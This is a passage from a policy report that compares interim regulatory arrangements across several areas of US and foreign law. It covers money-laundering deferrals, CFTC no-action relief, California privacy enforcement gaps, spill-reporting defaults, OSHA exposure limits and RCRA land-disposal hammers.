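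Modig, Inanoglu and Lynch (2025) later assessed the finished rule more favourably. They studied the 21 largest US trading firms over 100 days around the market crash of early 2020 and found that the firms' trading profits were consistent with fees, commissions and wider gaps between buying and selling prices, as one would expect from firms serving customers. However, the Federal Reserve was supporting markets heavily at the time, and a study of one crisis cannot show how the same firms would have fared without the rule.

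### Duties against money laundering

The USA PATRIOT Act, passed in October 2001, set 2002 start dates for two of its anti-money-laundering duties. Section 352 required every "financial institution" to have an anti-money-laundering programme by 24 April, with internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit. From 23 July, Section 312 required extra checks on accounts that US institutions hold for foreign banks and rich foreign customers. The Act used the Bank Secrecy Act's list of financial institutions, which includes pawnbrokers, travel agencies, car dealers and people involved in property closings as well as banks.

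For banks, section 312 worked roughly as an interim duty should. The Treasury had not finished its detailed rules by July 2002, so it issued an interim rule that required banks to comply with the statute itself and told them that a reasonable programme focused on the riskiest accounts would be acceptable. Most of the detailed rules followed in January 2006, so banks spent about three and a half years under the general standard. The Treasury deferred the duty for many other kinds of institution.

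Section 352 worked less well outside the sectors that were already closely supervised. In April 2002 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) gave a long list of businesses a six-month deferral of the duty, saying it needed time to study their risks. That November it extended the deferral indefinitely. Insurers and dealers in precious metals got their rules in 2005, and non-bank mortgage lenders in 2012. Pawnbrokers, travel agencies and car dealers still had none more than 20 years after the statutory date.

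The statute's list names investment companies but not investment advisers, who manage money for clients and run many private funds. FinCEN deferred the duty for private funds. It proposed a programme rule for some advisers in 2003, withdrew it in 2008, and proposed another in 2015. In August 2024 it adopted a rule that was to start in January 2026. In 2025 it moved to postpone the start to 1 January 2028 and said it would reconsider the rule's scope. If that date holds, advisers will come under a programme duty nearly 26 years after section 352 took effect.

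FinCEN first asked for comments on a programme rule for property closings in 2003. The rule it adopted in August 2024 is narrower and only requires the people who handle closings to report certain sales of homes to companies and trusts when the buyer does not use an ordinary mortgage. FinCEN postponed the start from December 2025 to 1 March 2026, and title companies challenged the rule in court. Even if the rule survives, it does not require the programme that section 352 mandated in 2002.

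### Whether relief nullified the law

Critics often objected to how the CFTC gave relief. Commissioner O'Malia complained of a "flurry" of hurried staff interpretations, with 18 no-action letters and question-and-answer documents due out in a single day, according to the Center for Financial Stability's *CFTC Commissioner O’Malia*. He later counted more than 200 letters and other pieces of guidance on 36 Dodd-Frank rules. Risk.net's *Commissioners attack CFTC's no-action letters* also reports a former colleague's claim that commissioners saw many of the documents only the night before.

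Peirce (2014), in *Regulating through the Back Door at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, argued that the agency had used staff letters, guidance and enforcement actions to impose binding obligations, arguably in breach of the Administrative Procedure Act. Letters that add obligations extend the law rather than nullify it, but they share with exemptions the fault of avoiding public comment.

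The charge of nullification fits better where a letter undid a finished rule. In 2012, after holding more than two dozen consultations and considering over 120 comments, the CFTC required dealers to tell customers the mid-market price of a swap before they traded, so that customers could see the dealer's mark-up. Staff later gave relief from the requirement at the request of a group representing some of the largest dealer banks. One objection, in a statement that the CFTC published, was that the letter repeated the banks' case without any independent analysis. The rules were already finished by then, so staff were using a tool for managing the transition to change them without a rulemaking.

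Regulators reply that the relief prevented disruption. In its 2011 order the CFTC said it wanted to ensure that "current practices will not be unduly disrupted" while it wrote the rules. Most of the 19 comment letters supported relief, which is unsurprising from an industry facing new duties, but Better Markets also called it "appropriate and reasonable". Nodal Exchange, a trading platform, told the CFTC in late 2011 that it had to register by July 2012 as one of two kinds of market, and the agency had not finished the rules for either. No one can check how much disruption the relief avoided, because the duties were suspended before their effects could be seen. The claim is still credible for swaps, because firms could not tell whether they were covered, the old exemptions were about to end, and most of the relief ended once the rules existed.

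The same defence is much weaker for money laundering, because a business knows whether it is a pawnbroker and section 352 itself lists what a programme must contain. Small businesses had a fair complaint about cost, and FinCEN had a fair reason to take a year or two to study the risks, but neither justifies a deferral that has lasted through several presidencies. In those sectors, the regulator's temporary exemption effectively replaced Congress's decision.

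Congress could limit such relief by capping its length. It did so in Title VII for some trading platforms, which could ask to keep their old legal status for no more than a year. The cap had little effect because the CFTC extended the relief under its general exemptive power when the year ran out. A cap works only if it also covers the regulator's other powers to exempt. Congress relied on a stronger threat for Dodd-Frank's mortgage provisions, whose requirements would bind lenders directly if the regulator missed its deadline.

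## Duties in force while enforcement waits: data protection

The exemptions in US finance released firms from the duty. Legislators can instead keep the duty in force and postpone only the penalties, as in the warehouse timetable. Privacy laws often do this, and South Korea has taken the same approach to AI by postponing fines under its AI statute.

The delay gives businesses time to find and fix mistakes. The public's protection in the meantime depends largely on two drafting choices. The first is whether the authorities can later punish violations committed during the gap, because if they cannot, the delay works as an amnesty. The second is whether anyone besides the regulator, such as a customer claiming damages, can enforce the duty during the gap.

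### California's six-month gap

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) of 2018 gave residents the right to learn what personal data a business holds about them, to demand its deletion and to stop its sale. A business that sells such data must put a link titled "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" on its homepage. The Act took effect on 1 January 2020.

The original text required the state's Attorney General to finish his regulations by the same day. Three months after passing the law, the legislature moved that deadline to 1 July 2020, according to the history in *California Privacy Protection Agency v. Superior Court of Sacramento County* (2024), a California Court of Appeal decision. The legislature also barred him from suing businesses until 1 July 2020 or six months after he published final regulations, whichever came first. As with the Volcker rule, late regulations could not delay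 enforcement past 1 July 2020.

The CCPA regulations were late. In March 2020 more than 60 businesses and trade groups asked for a six-month delay in enforcement (Daly 2020), but California Attorney General Xavier Becerra kept to the schedule. His office had sent warning notices by 10 July, and the regulations took effect on 14 August, according to Crowell & Moring's *California Attorney General Begins Enforcement of CCPA Even Ahead of Regulations’ Approval* (2020). He therefore enforced the statute without regulations for about six weeks.

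The Act gave businesses 30 days after a warning to fix a violation before they risked a penalty. But the Attorney General could still pursue violations from before enforcement began, going back to 1 January, with penalties of up to $7,500 each, according to the law firm Stradling in *California Attorney General Wastes No Time Beginning CCPA Enforcement*.

### What companies did before anyone could fine them

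Hardly any website had a reason to post a "Do Not Sell" link before the Act, so the links are good evidence of what the duty achieved on its own. *A Report on Businesses’ Implementation of the California Consumer Privacy Act* (2020), by the law firm Holland & Knight, examined the websites of 125 of the largest US companies two weeks after the Act took effect and found substantial differences in how they handled opt-outs and other requests. The firm's *Many Companies Still Have Lots to Do Before CCPA Enforcement Begins* (2020) reported that most large companies had spent significant time and money on the statute, but many seemed reluctant to build anything that only the draft regulations required.

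Consumer Reports (2020) tested the law's opt-out in May and June 2020, before anyone could enforce it. Volunteers asked data brokers, companies that sell information about people they have no direct dealings with, to stop selling their data. The final analysis covered 642 requests by 403 people, three to each of 214 brokers. At least 24 brokers had no opt-out link on their homepage, and burdensome or broken procedures caused at least 14% of the requests to fail. The volunteers probably knew more about privacy than most Californians, so ordinary users may have fared worse.

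Most large websites that acknowledged selling data offered an opt-out link. O'Connor, Nurwono and colleagues (2021), in *(Un)clear and (In)conspicuous*, checked the 500 most visited US sites by hand in the first two weeks of July 2020. Of the 207 that acknowledged selling data, 173 (84%) had an opt-out link on the homepage. Another 116 said they did not sell data, and 163 neither offered an opt-out nor denied selling.

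Across the wider web, compliance looked much worse. In *Setting the Bar Low*, Van Nortwick and Wilson (2022) crawled 497,870 English-language homepages in July and August 2020. They estimated that 9,998 of the sites had enough Californian visitors to fall under the Act, and only 18% of those had the link. That figure understates compliance, because sites that sell no data need no link, and the crawl ran from Boston, while some sites hid the link from visitors outside California. Even so, about 80% of the 9,998 sites carried third-party advertising or tracking and had no link.

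The gap between 89% and 18% suggests that the main problem was deciding who was covered. Brokers had registered with the state as sellers of data, so they could hardly claim that the Act did not apply to them. Other companies could argue that sharing data with advertisers was not a "sale", and Consumer Reports noted that Facebook and Google claimed their data sharing fell outside the Act. The August regulations did not settle what counted as a sale. The CFTC had faced much the same problem of coverage with the term "swap dealer".

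Compliance among the top sites later improved. When O'Connor and colleagues repeated the check, they found that the number of ambiguous sites had fallen from 163 to 53 by early 2021 and to 30 by July 2021. Most of the improvement came from sites that began to say they did not sell data, while the number offering an opt-out rose only from 207 to 230. Enforcement and the regulations had begun within weeks of each other, so the study cannot separate their effects.

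Many companies that complied early did not update their sites when the rules changed. The first regulations allowed the shorter wording "Do Not Sell My Info", which the state withdrew in October 2020. Of the 3,806 sites that Van Nortwick and Wilson had found using it in the summer, only 876 had switched to the longer wording by December. Many companies seem to have treated compliance as a one-time task, which is a reason to keep interim requirements close to the likely final ones.

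Penalties came much later than the statute suggested. By July 2021, 75% of the businesses that received a notice had fixed the problem within 30 days, according to figures from the new Attorney General, Rob Bonta, reported by the law firm Mintz (2021). *First Year of CCPA Enforcement is Dominated by the "Cure" Period* (ZwillGen, 2021) reports that his office had levied no public fines by then. In August 2022, more than two and a half years after the duty began, the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million over allegations that included ignoring opt-out requests.

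### Two courts and a late regulator

In November 2020 Californian voters approved the California Privacy Rights Act (CPRA), which expanded the CCPA and created the California Privacy Protection Agency. The agency had to adopt final regulations in 15 areas by 1 July 2022. The new duties would bind from 1 January 2023, but enforcement would start on 1 July 2023 and cover only violations on or after that day. The CPRA therefore granted an amnesty for the first six months of the new duties, although the older CCPA duties remained enforceable throughout.

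The agency published its proposals a week after the deadline for finishing them. It won final approval for rules in 12 of the 15 areas on 29 March 2023, which left businesses three months instead of a year to prepare. The California Chamber of Commerce sued the next day. It argued that enforcing a law would be unfair when businesses "don't even know what the rules are yet", as CalChamber's *Sac Court* (2023) put it. The fair-notice defence rests on the same concern, but the Chamber wanted enforcement delayed in advance for all businesses.

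On 30 June 2023, the day before enforcement was due to begin, Judge James Arguelles granted most of what the Chamber had asked for in *California Chamber of Commerce v. California Privacy Protection Agency*. He read "shall" as making the 2022 deadline for final rules mandatory. Because the voters had set enforcement to begin a year after that deadline, he inferred that they wanted businesses to have time between the final rules and the first penalties. He would not let the agency rely on the enforcement date while ignoring the deadline for the rules. The Chamber did not have to prove that the delay had harmed anyone.

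The judge rejected a request to suspend all enforcement until a year after the last regulation became final, because that would defeat the voters' aim of protecting privacy. He made each regulation enforceable 12 months after it became final, which meant 29 March 2024 for the first batch. The order covered only the regulations, so the agency could still enforce the statute itself.

On 9 February 2024 the Court of Appeal reversed the trial judge. It agreed that the agency had missed a mandatory deadline, but the Act gave a specific enforcement date and did not tie it to the completion of the regulations. The year between the rulemaking deadline and the enforcement date may have been meant to give businesses time to prepare, as the Chamber said, or to give a new agency time to hire staff and set up its procedures. A court can order an agency to do only what the law clearly requires, and the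 Act contained no "explicit and forceful language" requiring a delay.

The judges also pointed to other protections. The agency's own regulations let it consider how recently a requirement had taken effect and whether a business had tried in good faith to comply. The Chamber could also have asked a court to compel the overdue regulations, but it waited nine months, until most were finished, and then sought a delay.

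The Chamber asked the California Supreme Court to review the decision. According to Jenner & Block's *California Consumer Privacy Act Rules* (2024), the Chamber argued that the Court of Appeal had invented a higher standard for reading statutes and disregarded the voters' wish for a year's delay. The Supreme Court declined review in April 2024 (Digital Policy Alert, *Lawsuit to Delay Implementation of New Data Privacy Regulations*).

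The appeal court interpreted the text better, and its ruling also gives businesses better incentives. Under the trial court's order, each month of delay by the regulator would have postponed enforcement by another month, so businesses would have had little reason to press for the rules. The drawback of the appeal court's ruling is that the agency faced no consequences for being late.

By the time of the reversal, the trial court's stay had only seven weeks left. The decision mattered more for the three unfinished areas: cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions. In these areas, the CPRA required the agency to write regulations imposing duties on businesses, so no duty existed without them, and the agency had promised not to enforce in the meantime. Those regulations took effect in January 2026, but the agency gave businesses until January 2027 to comply with the rules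 on automated decisions and until April 2028 to submit the first audit reports.

Evidence from the CPRA's first year suggests that the compliance date mattered more than the enforcement date. Charatan (2023), in *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back*, visited 25,000 popular websites 13 times between November 2022 and November 2023 to record their response to an automatic opt-out signal from the browser. The number that reported honouring it rose from 235 to 715 by January 2023, when the CPRA took effect, and then rose slowly to 814, with no visible jump at the July enforcement date.

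The July result is weaker than it looks, because Judge Arguelles had suspended the new regulations the day before. The January result is not a clean test of a duty without penalties either, because the state already treated the signals as binding under the old law and had just made Sephora pay. The agency itself had issued no fines by February 2024, according to Ropes & Gray's *California Court of Appeal Restores CPPA Authority to Enforce Privacy Regulations* (2024). But in the first quarter of 2026, the agency and the Attorney General together imposed more than $4.22 million in penalties, according to Paul, Weiss' *California Privacy Updates* (2026).

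### A temporary duty that has lasted 17 years

HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, covers hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but not most health apps. In February 2009 Congress passed the HITECH Act, which required both groups to tell people when their "unsecured" health information was breached. No federal law had required such notice before, according to the congressional report reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Changes in the HITECH Act of 2009*.

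The duty depended on what "unsecured" meant, and Congress gave the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) 60 days to specify which technologies made data secure. If HHS missed the deadline, a definition in the Act would apply. Data would count as unsecured unless it was made unreadable to outsiders by a technology standard that an organisation accredited by the American National Standards Institute had developed or endorsed. Companies could have applied this definition without HHS guidance, but they never needed to, because HHS issued its guidance on 17 April 2009, a day early. The definition may have encouraged HHS to meet the deadline, although guidance is also much easier to produce than a full rulemaking.

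HHS and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles businesses outside HIPAA, published their breach regulations that August, and the duties took effect in September. Both agencies said they would not penalise anyone for failing to report breaches discovered before 22 February 2010. The regulators themselves therefore chose to withhold penalties for five months, although businesses already had the detailed rules.

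Congress called the duty on health apps "temporary" because it expected to pass a general law on data breaches. The section ends when regulations implementing such a law take effect, according to FindLaw's *42 U.S.C. § 17937*, which avoids a gap between the old duty and its replacement. But nothing obliges Congress to pass the replacement, and it has not done so. The section was still in the US Code in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Temporary Breach Notification Requirement for Vendors of Personal Health Records*, and the duty has now applied for 17 years.

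The rule had little visible effect for most of that time. The FTC brought its first case under it in February 2023, when the prescription-discount company GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million for sharing users' health data with advertisers without telling them. The 2009 text was written for "personal health records", which were then mostly online files that patients assembled from their doctors' records. In 2021 the FTC announced that the term covered many health and fitness apps, over the dissent of two commissioners who objected to making the change outside a rulemaking. It amended the regulations to match in 2024. The old wording had tied the rule to a narrow view of the market, but the FTC could at least update its regulations without waiting for Congress.

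### Brazil and India

Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, took effect on 18 September 2020, several weeks before the new data protection authority had a board. The authority could not impose sanctions until 1 August 2021, and it issued its first fine in July 2023. But people could sue for damages, individually or in group actions, as soon as the law took effect. Eleven days later, a judge in São Paulo ordered the property developer Cyrela to pay a customer 10,000 reais for passing on his data to other companies. An appeal court later overturned the award. The right to sue therefore made the duty enforceable at once, but it was still hard to predict how courts would apply it.

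India enacted its Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023 but chose not to bring any of it into force until it published the rules in November 2025. The government then brought into force only the provisions that set up the enforcement board and a few others. Under the published schedule, the main duties on businesses begin in May 2027, three years and nine months after enactment.

| Law | Period with duties but no penalties | What residents could enforce in that period |
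|---|---|---|
| California, CCPA | January to June 2020 | Damages claims for some data breaches, but not for ignored opt-out requests |
| California, CPRA | January to June 2023 | The same breach claims, with the state still enforcing the older duties |
| US, HITECH (health apps) | September 2009 to February 2010 | Nothing under the Act |
| Brazil, LGPD | September 2020 to July 2021 | Damages claims for harm from any violation |
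| India, 2023 Act | None, as the main duties have not started | Nothing under the Act, but compensation under an older law for careless handling of sensitive data |

Indian businesses have avoided the guesswork that Californian ones faced in 2020, but the arrangement has considerable drawbacks for residents. The older law, section 43A of the Information Technology Act, lets people claim compensation only from companies that were negligent in protecting sensitive data. When the 2023 Act's duties start in 2027, Indians will gain much broader rights, but the Act will also repeal section 43A without replacing the right to compensation. Fines under the new Act go to the government.

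## Default limits that apply until a regulator replaces them: chemicals and products

Several of the duties described so far stalled because the statute left out something essential, such as the volume of trading that made a firm a "swap dealer". Legislators can avoid this by writing a number, definition or ban into the statute and letting the regulator change it later. Such a provision, like HITECH's fallback definition of secure data, is a statutory default.

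In the battery act, a default might require operators to report any fire involving more than one kilogram of cells until the regulator sets another figure. Operators would know what to report from the first day. But legislators pick the figure before anyone has studied the question properly, and it may stay in force long after that study is done. Three American laws on dangerous substances used ready-made limits in this way. Regulators steadily revised the limits under one law, revised those under another years late, and have left most of those under the third unchanged since 1971.

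### Reporting chemical spills

The Superfund law of 1980 (CERCLA) requires whoever is in charge of a ship or facility to call the National Response Center as soon as they learn that it has released a "reportable quantity" of a hazardous substance. Officials then decide whether to respond. Under the original act, anyone who failed to report risked a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

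Congress told EPA to set the quantities, but the duty applied even before EPA did so. Section 102, as reproduced in the US Code (2019), sets the quantity at one pound "unless and until superseded by regulations", except for substances that already had one under the Clean Water Act.

The one-pound default was crude because it applied to both acetone, the solvent in nail-varnish remover, and aldicarb, a highly poisonous pesticide. The table in the Code of Federal Regulations (2025) now lists acetone at 5,000 pounds and aldicarb still at one pound.

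In a September 1986 Federal Register notice, EPA explained how it chose its own figures. It scored each substance on six properties: toxicity to aquatic life, toxicity to mammals, ignitability, reactivity, long-term toxicity and potential to cause cancer. Each score corresponded to 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 pounds, and EPA took the lowest. If the substance broke down quickly in the environment, the agency moved the figure up one level. New fish data gave a figure of one pound for the pesticide phorate, but EPA raised it to ten because phorate breaks down readily in water.

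This method was quick because EPA did not have to prove that any particular quantity was dangerous. The agency described the figures as a trigger for notification and had already decided against using full risk assessments to set them. One commenter wanted EPA to keep each substance's statutory figure until it had shown that the substance did not cause cancer or long-term harm. EPA replied that proving this would greatly strain its resources for little benefit.

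Even so, the work took most of a decade. EPA first proposed figures in May 1983, finished 340 substances in April 1985, and finished another 102 in September 1986, bringing the total to 62% of the 717 listed substances. The other 275 needed further study for cancer risk or long-term toxicity. In October 1986 Congress ordered EPA to finish by 30 April 1988. Benzene, a carcinogen, did not get its figure until August 1989.

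EPA changed most of the starting figures in its September 1986 batch. It raised those for 31 individual substances and seven types of industrial waste, lowered 30 and kept 34. One pound is the lowest step on the scale, so the 30 figures it lowered must all have come from the Clean Water Act. The one-pound default was usually too strict, but not for radioactive materials. EPA now measures those in curies, a unit of radioactivity, and its highest reporting level is 1,000 curies, while a pound of cobalt-60 contains roughly half a million.

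The default also covers new substances without any action by EPA, because CERCLA defines hazardous substances largely by reference to other environmental laws. When Congress expanded the list of hazardous air pollutants on 15 November 1990, 47 more chemicals became reportable at one pound that day. EPA replaced those figures in its June 1995 rule, *Reportable Quantity Adjustments*, which it estimated would save industry and government about $500,000 a year.

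Industry had helped to change the figures. All 84 commenters on MDI, an ingredient of polyurethane foam, supported raising its figure to 5,000 pounds, as did 75 of the 76 who wrote about ethylene glycol, which airports use to de-ice aircraft. Several commenters ran new fish-toxicity studies on xylenes, and after reviewing the data EPA set the figure for one of them, m-xylene, at 1,000 pounds instead of the 100 it had proposed. Companies had good reason to supply this evidence, because they had to report trivial spills for as long as the default applied.

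By 2002 EPA had replaced every figure inherited from the Clean Water Act, according to its *Correction of Typographical Errors and Removal of Obsolete Language in Regulations* (2002). Few substances appear to remain on the one-pound default, compared with the hundreds EPA has reviewed. They include a waste from making dyes and pigments, the solvent 1-bromopropane (added in 2022), and PFOA and PFOS (added in 2024), two long-lasting chemicals found in some firefighting foams. In its *FAQs on Release Reporting Requirements for the Final Rule*, EPA explains that it may raise or lower the PFOA and PFOS figure once it starts receiving release reports, so reports made under the default could inform the figure that replaces it.

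### Phthalates in toys

Phthalates are chemicals that soften plastic, and some may interfere with hormones. The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 permanently banned three of them (DEHP, DBP and BBP) in children's toys and child care articles at concentrations above 0.1%. It provisionally banned three others (DINP, DNOP and DIDP), but only in child care articles and in toys that a child could put in the mouth. A toy met this test if one of its dimensions was under five centimetres, but not if a child could only lick it.

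Both bans began on 10 February 2009. The act required the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to convene a Chronic Hazard Advisory Panel of scientists to study the effects of all phthalates and their substitutes on children's health. The CPSC would then decide by regulation whether to keep the interim ban. The interim ban would stay in force until the CPSC issued that regulation, even if the panel or the agency was late.

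The panel reported in July 2014, more than five years after the ban began. It recommended banning five phthalates, including DINP, according to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2018). The CPSC missed its 14 January 2015 deadline for issuing the final rule. In December 2016 the Natural Resources Defense Council and two other advocacy groups sued, the National Law Review reports. A consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, followed in August 2017. The commissioners voted for the rule on 18 October, and the court dismissed the suit on 31 October.

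The resulting rule, *Prohibition of Children's Toys and Child Care Articles Containing Specified Phthalates*, made the ban on DINP permanent and extended it to all children's toys, including those too big to fit in a mouth. The CPSC lifted the bans on DNOP and DIDP and banned four phthalates that Congress had not named. The changes took effect in April 2018. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted that the rule's scope and supporting data remained controversial.

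Toy makers went without DNOP and DIDP for nine years, the last three of them after the CPSC's deadline to decide. Children could still be exposed to the four extra phthalates for almost four years after the panel reported. But the missed deadline gave the advocacy groups a definite basis for a lawsuit. The CPSC was 23 months overdue when they sued, and it issued the rule within ten months of the suit.

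### Chemicals in workplace air

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 led to the creation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator. Congress wanted standards in force quickly, so section 6(a) gave the agency two years to adopt existing ones without a public hearing or comments. The resulting exposure limits are not strictly a statutory default, because OSHA adopted them itself, but they served the same function by setting a limit for each substance until the agency wrote a better one.

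In 1971 OSHA used this power to issue permissible exposure limits, which cap the concentration of a substance in the air workers breathe. Most of the limits came from a 1968 table by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a professional association, according to *Senco Products, Inc*, a decision of the commission that reviews OSHA's citations. The federal government already applied the 1968 figures to its own contractors.

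Replacing a limit is much harder than adopting one was. According to *Preventing Illness and Injury in the Workplace*, a 1985 report by Congress's technology office, OSHA must publish a proposal, hold a hearing if any interested party requests one (as always happens with major, controversial standards), and publish the final standard with its reasons. Anyone whom the standard may harm can then challenge it in a federal appeals court. By 1989 OSHA had completed only 24 standards for individual substances.

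The agency then tried to update the old limits all at once. It proposed a 433-page revision in the Federal Register in June 1988 and issued the final rule in January 1989. The rule covered 428 substances. It left 51 limits unchanged, raised one, and tightened or introduced the other 376. The agency did not review another 168 substances in the 1971 tables, according to OSHA (1993).

Industry groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, sued. On 7 July 1992 a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in *AFL-CIO v. OSHA*, holding that substantial evidence did not support it (Environmental Law Reporter, 1992). Judge Fay wrote that OSHA could cover many substances in one rulemaking but had to justify each limit separately. The court cancelled all 428 limits, though some may well have met that standard.

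The union had won its case, but Seminario, speaking for the AFL-CIO, told the Multinational Monitor (1992) that the outcome was extreme, though the court's reasoning "was not incorrect." She wanted the unchallenged limits to "stay in effect" and the others to go back to OSHA. She also wanted Congress to reform the 1970 act.

The court held back its order at OSHA's request while the government considered an appeal. According to a training page by NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, OSHA enforced only the older limits from 22 March 1993, which the 1989 rule had kept in a "transitional" column while employers adjusted. Workers lost the new limits about four years after OSHA issued them.

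In November 2015 OSHA's head, David Michaels, called the agency's exposure limits "dangerously out of date", the trade magazine ISHN (2015) reported. They covered fewer than 500 of the tens of thousands of chemicals in commercial use, and 95% had not changed since 1971. OSHA has also published tables comparing its limits with those of California, a federal research institute and the current ACGIH list. When the tables came out, Michaels advised employers to use the other figures, because obeying OSHA's "will not guarantee that workers will be safe", according to Safety News Alert. Employers can ignore that advice and still comply with the 1971 limits.

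OSHA's limits are the clearest case of lock-in among the interim measures covered so far. Private experts kept revising the list that OSHA had copied, but most of the legal limits did not change.

### Why regulators revised some defaults and not others

| | Spill reporting | Phthalates | Workplace air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date for review | None until 1986, then April 1988 | January 2015, after the panel's report | None |
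| Assigned reviewer | EPA | Scientific panel, then CPSC | OSHA, with no duty to start |
| Cost of changing a figure | Low: a score on a published scale | Moderate: one scientific study and one rule | High: separate evidence for each limit |
| Who lost from delay | Companies reporting trivial spills | Toy makers (two phthalates) and children (four others) | Workers |

The difficulty of changing the default limits probably mattered most. EPA replaced 340 reporting quantities in a single rule, while OSHA tried to revise several hundred exposure limits and lost them all in court. Revising even one limit can take OSHA a very long time, as it did for hexavalent chromium. Courts reasonably ask for more proof for exposure limits, because a lower one may require a company to rebuild a ventilation system, whereas a lower reporting quantity means some extra phone calls and paperwork.

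That does not justify the contrast within OSHA's own statute, which let the agency adopt the 1968 list without a hearing but required the full procedure to adopt a newer version of the same list. A legislature could let the regulator update borrowed limits every few years through a short procedure with public comment. Employers would object, with some reason, that a private association would then be writing much of the law. But the same association wrote most of the 1971 limits, which still bind employers.

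Whether a default was strict or lenient also affected who pushed for change. The one-pound figure was usually too strict, so the companies with the best data had reason to share it. The 1971 exposure limits are usually too lenient, so employers save money while those limits remain, and the people who would benefit from stricter limits have fewer resources to produce evidence. Even strict defaults could take years to change. EPA took four years and seven months to raise the figure for MDI, though no commenter opposed it, and toy makers waited even longer for the interim bans on DNOP and DIDP to be lifted. A strict default is much easier to defend when it only requires a report than when it bans a product.

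Review deadlines had less effect than their prominence in statutes suggests. EPA had revised most of its list before Congress gave it a deadline, and the CPSC missed the one it had. The deadlines mainly helped people willing to sue. The groups in the phthalates case could cite a specific deadline in January 2015, while the groups seeking a chromium limit had none to cite. A deadline matters more when the limit is based on something that changes quickly, as the compute thresholds in AI laws are, whereas a solvent's toxicity stays the same even if knowledge of it improves.

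Drafters should also decide what applies if a court strikes down the replacement. After *AFL-CIO v. OSHA*, the 1971 limits came back for every substance that had one, and substances first given a limit in 1989 lost it. Congress could have provided that unchallenged new limits would survive, as the union wanted. It could also have let the challenged limits stand for a fixed period while OSHA supplied the missing evidence.

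## Penalties that fall if the regulator is late

A default like the one-pound spill limit applies from the first day. Legislators can also write a default that takes effect only if the regulator misses a deadline. This is called a hammer, and it is usually harsher than anything the regulator would write. In the battery act, a hammer might ban warehouses from storing lithium batteries starting on day 365 if the regulator had not finished its fire-plan rule by then. The best-known example is the 1984 reform of US hazardous-waste law.

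### The land-disposal bans

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 (RCRA) gave EPA 18 months to write rules for hazardous waste, from production to disposal. EPA missed the deadline and issued the main rules between 1980 and 1983, some of them under court order. By then Congress had also lost confidence in EPA because of a scandal over political favouritism in the agency's waste programmes. Mugdan and Adler, both EPA lawyers, concluded in *The 1984 RCRA Amendments* that Congress had decided to act "as its own regulatory agency".

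The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984 set 76 deadlines for EPA, eight of them with hammers. The most important hammers concerned land disposal, which includes landfills, waste piles, injection wells and surface impoundments (open ponds). Land disposal was the cheapest way to get rid of waste, but the waste tended to leak into groundwater.

Congress divided hazardous wastes into groups and set a date by which EPA had to publish treatment standards for each group. A standard set either a maximum concentration of dangerous chemicals or a treatment method such as incineration. Waste that met its standard could still go to a landfill, but untreated waste could not. If EPA published no standard by the deadline, the strictest version of the ban would keep even thoroughly treated waste out of landfills, because there would be no standard for it to meet (Hill 1991, *An Overview of RCRA*).

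A company could also avoid the ban by showing that nothing hazardous would migrate from the site for as long as the waste remained dangerous. In *The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984*, Rosbe and Gulley (1984) thought this test nearly impossible to meet.

| Deadline | Wastes | If EPA had no standard |
|---|---|---|
| 8 November 1986 | Certain solvents and dioxins | Ban |
| 8 July 1987 | The "California list", including strong acids and liquids high in cyanide, heavy metals or PCBs | Ban |
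| 8 August 1988 | First third of the remaining listed wastes | Restrictions (soft hammer) |
| 8 June 1989 | Second third | Restrictions (soft hammer) |
| 8 May 1990 | Everything left | Ban (hard hammer) |

Under the soft hammer, a company could keep sending untreated waste to a landfill or surface impoundment only if the site met the standards for new facilities and the company certified that it had looked for treatment and found no practical alternative to disposal. Those standards generally required two liners, groundwater monitoring and a system for collecting the liquid that seeps through. The hard hammer ended this option in May 1990 for any waste that still lacked a treatment standard.

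EPA could postpone a ban for up to two years if the country did not have enough treatment plants for a particular waste, a problem that faster rulemaking would not solve. It could also give a company one more year, renewable once, if the company had a binding contract to provide treatment capacity that was not yet ready. During these extensions, waste sent to a landfill or surface impoundment had to go to one that met the standards for new facilities.

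A different hammer covered businesses that produced between 100 and 1,000 kilograms of hazardous waste a month, such as dry cleaners and petrol stations. Congress gave EPA until 31 March 1986 to write rules for them. If EPA missed the deadline, about 130,000 businesses would have to send their waste to regulated sites, track each shipment on an official form, report missing forms and keep copies for three years. These default rules were workable on their own, so a missed deadline would have caused much less disruption than a land-disposal ban.

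### How EPA performed

GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1988) reports that 66 of the 76 deadlines had passed by April 1988. Four of the 66 had hammers, and EPA had finished the work for three of them, which covered small producers, solvents and dioxins, and the California list. It had finished the work for 24 of the 62 without hammers (39%). The fourth deadline with a hammer concerned 150 petitions from companies that wanted particular wastes taken off the hazardous list. EPA had decided 147 by the deadline, and the temporary exemptions for the other three ended.

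Four deadlines are too few to prove much. If EPA had finished 27 of the 66 tasks at random, it would have finished at least three of any given four about 18% of the time. Congress also presumably attached hammers to the tasks it cared about most. EPA (1984) said when the 1984 act was signed that it was already working on a land-disposal ban and on controls for small producers.

The later land-disposal deadlines are better evidence. Hill reported that EPA issued all the treatment standards on time. EPA (1990) announced the last of the five sets on 8 May 1990, the day of the hard hammer. The rule, *Land Disposal Restrictions for Third Third Scheduled Wastes* (1990), filled about 200 pages of the Federal Register on 1 June.

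Hill's account is too generous to EPA about the two soft deadlines. The preamble to EPA's August 1988 rule has a section on soft-hammer requirements, which the agency would hardly have needed if every waste in the first third had a standard. EPA left some wastes from the first two thirds without standards until 1990, when the hard hammer would have banned them.

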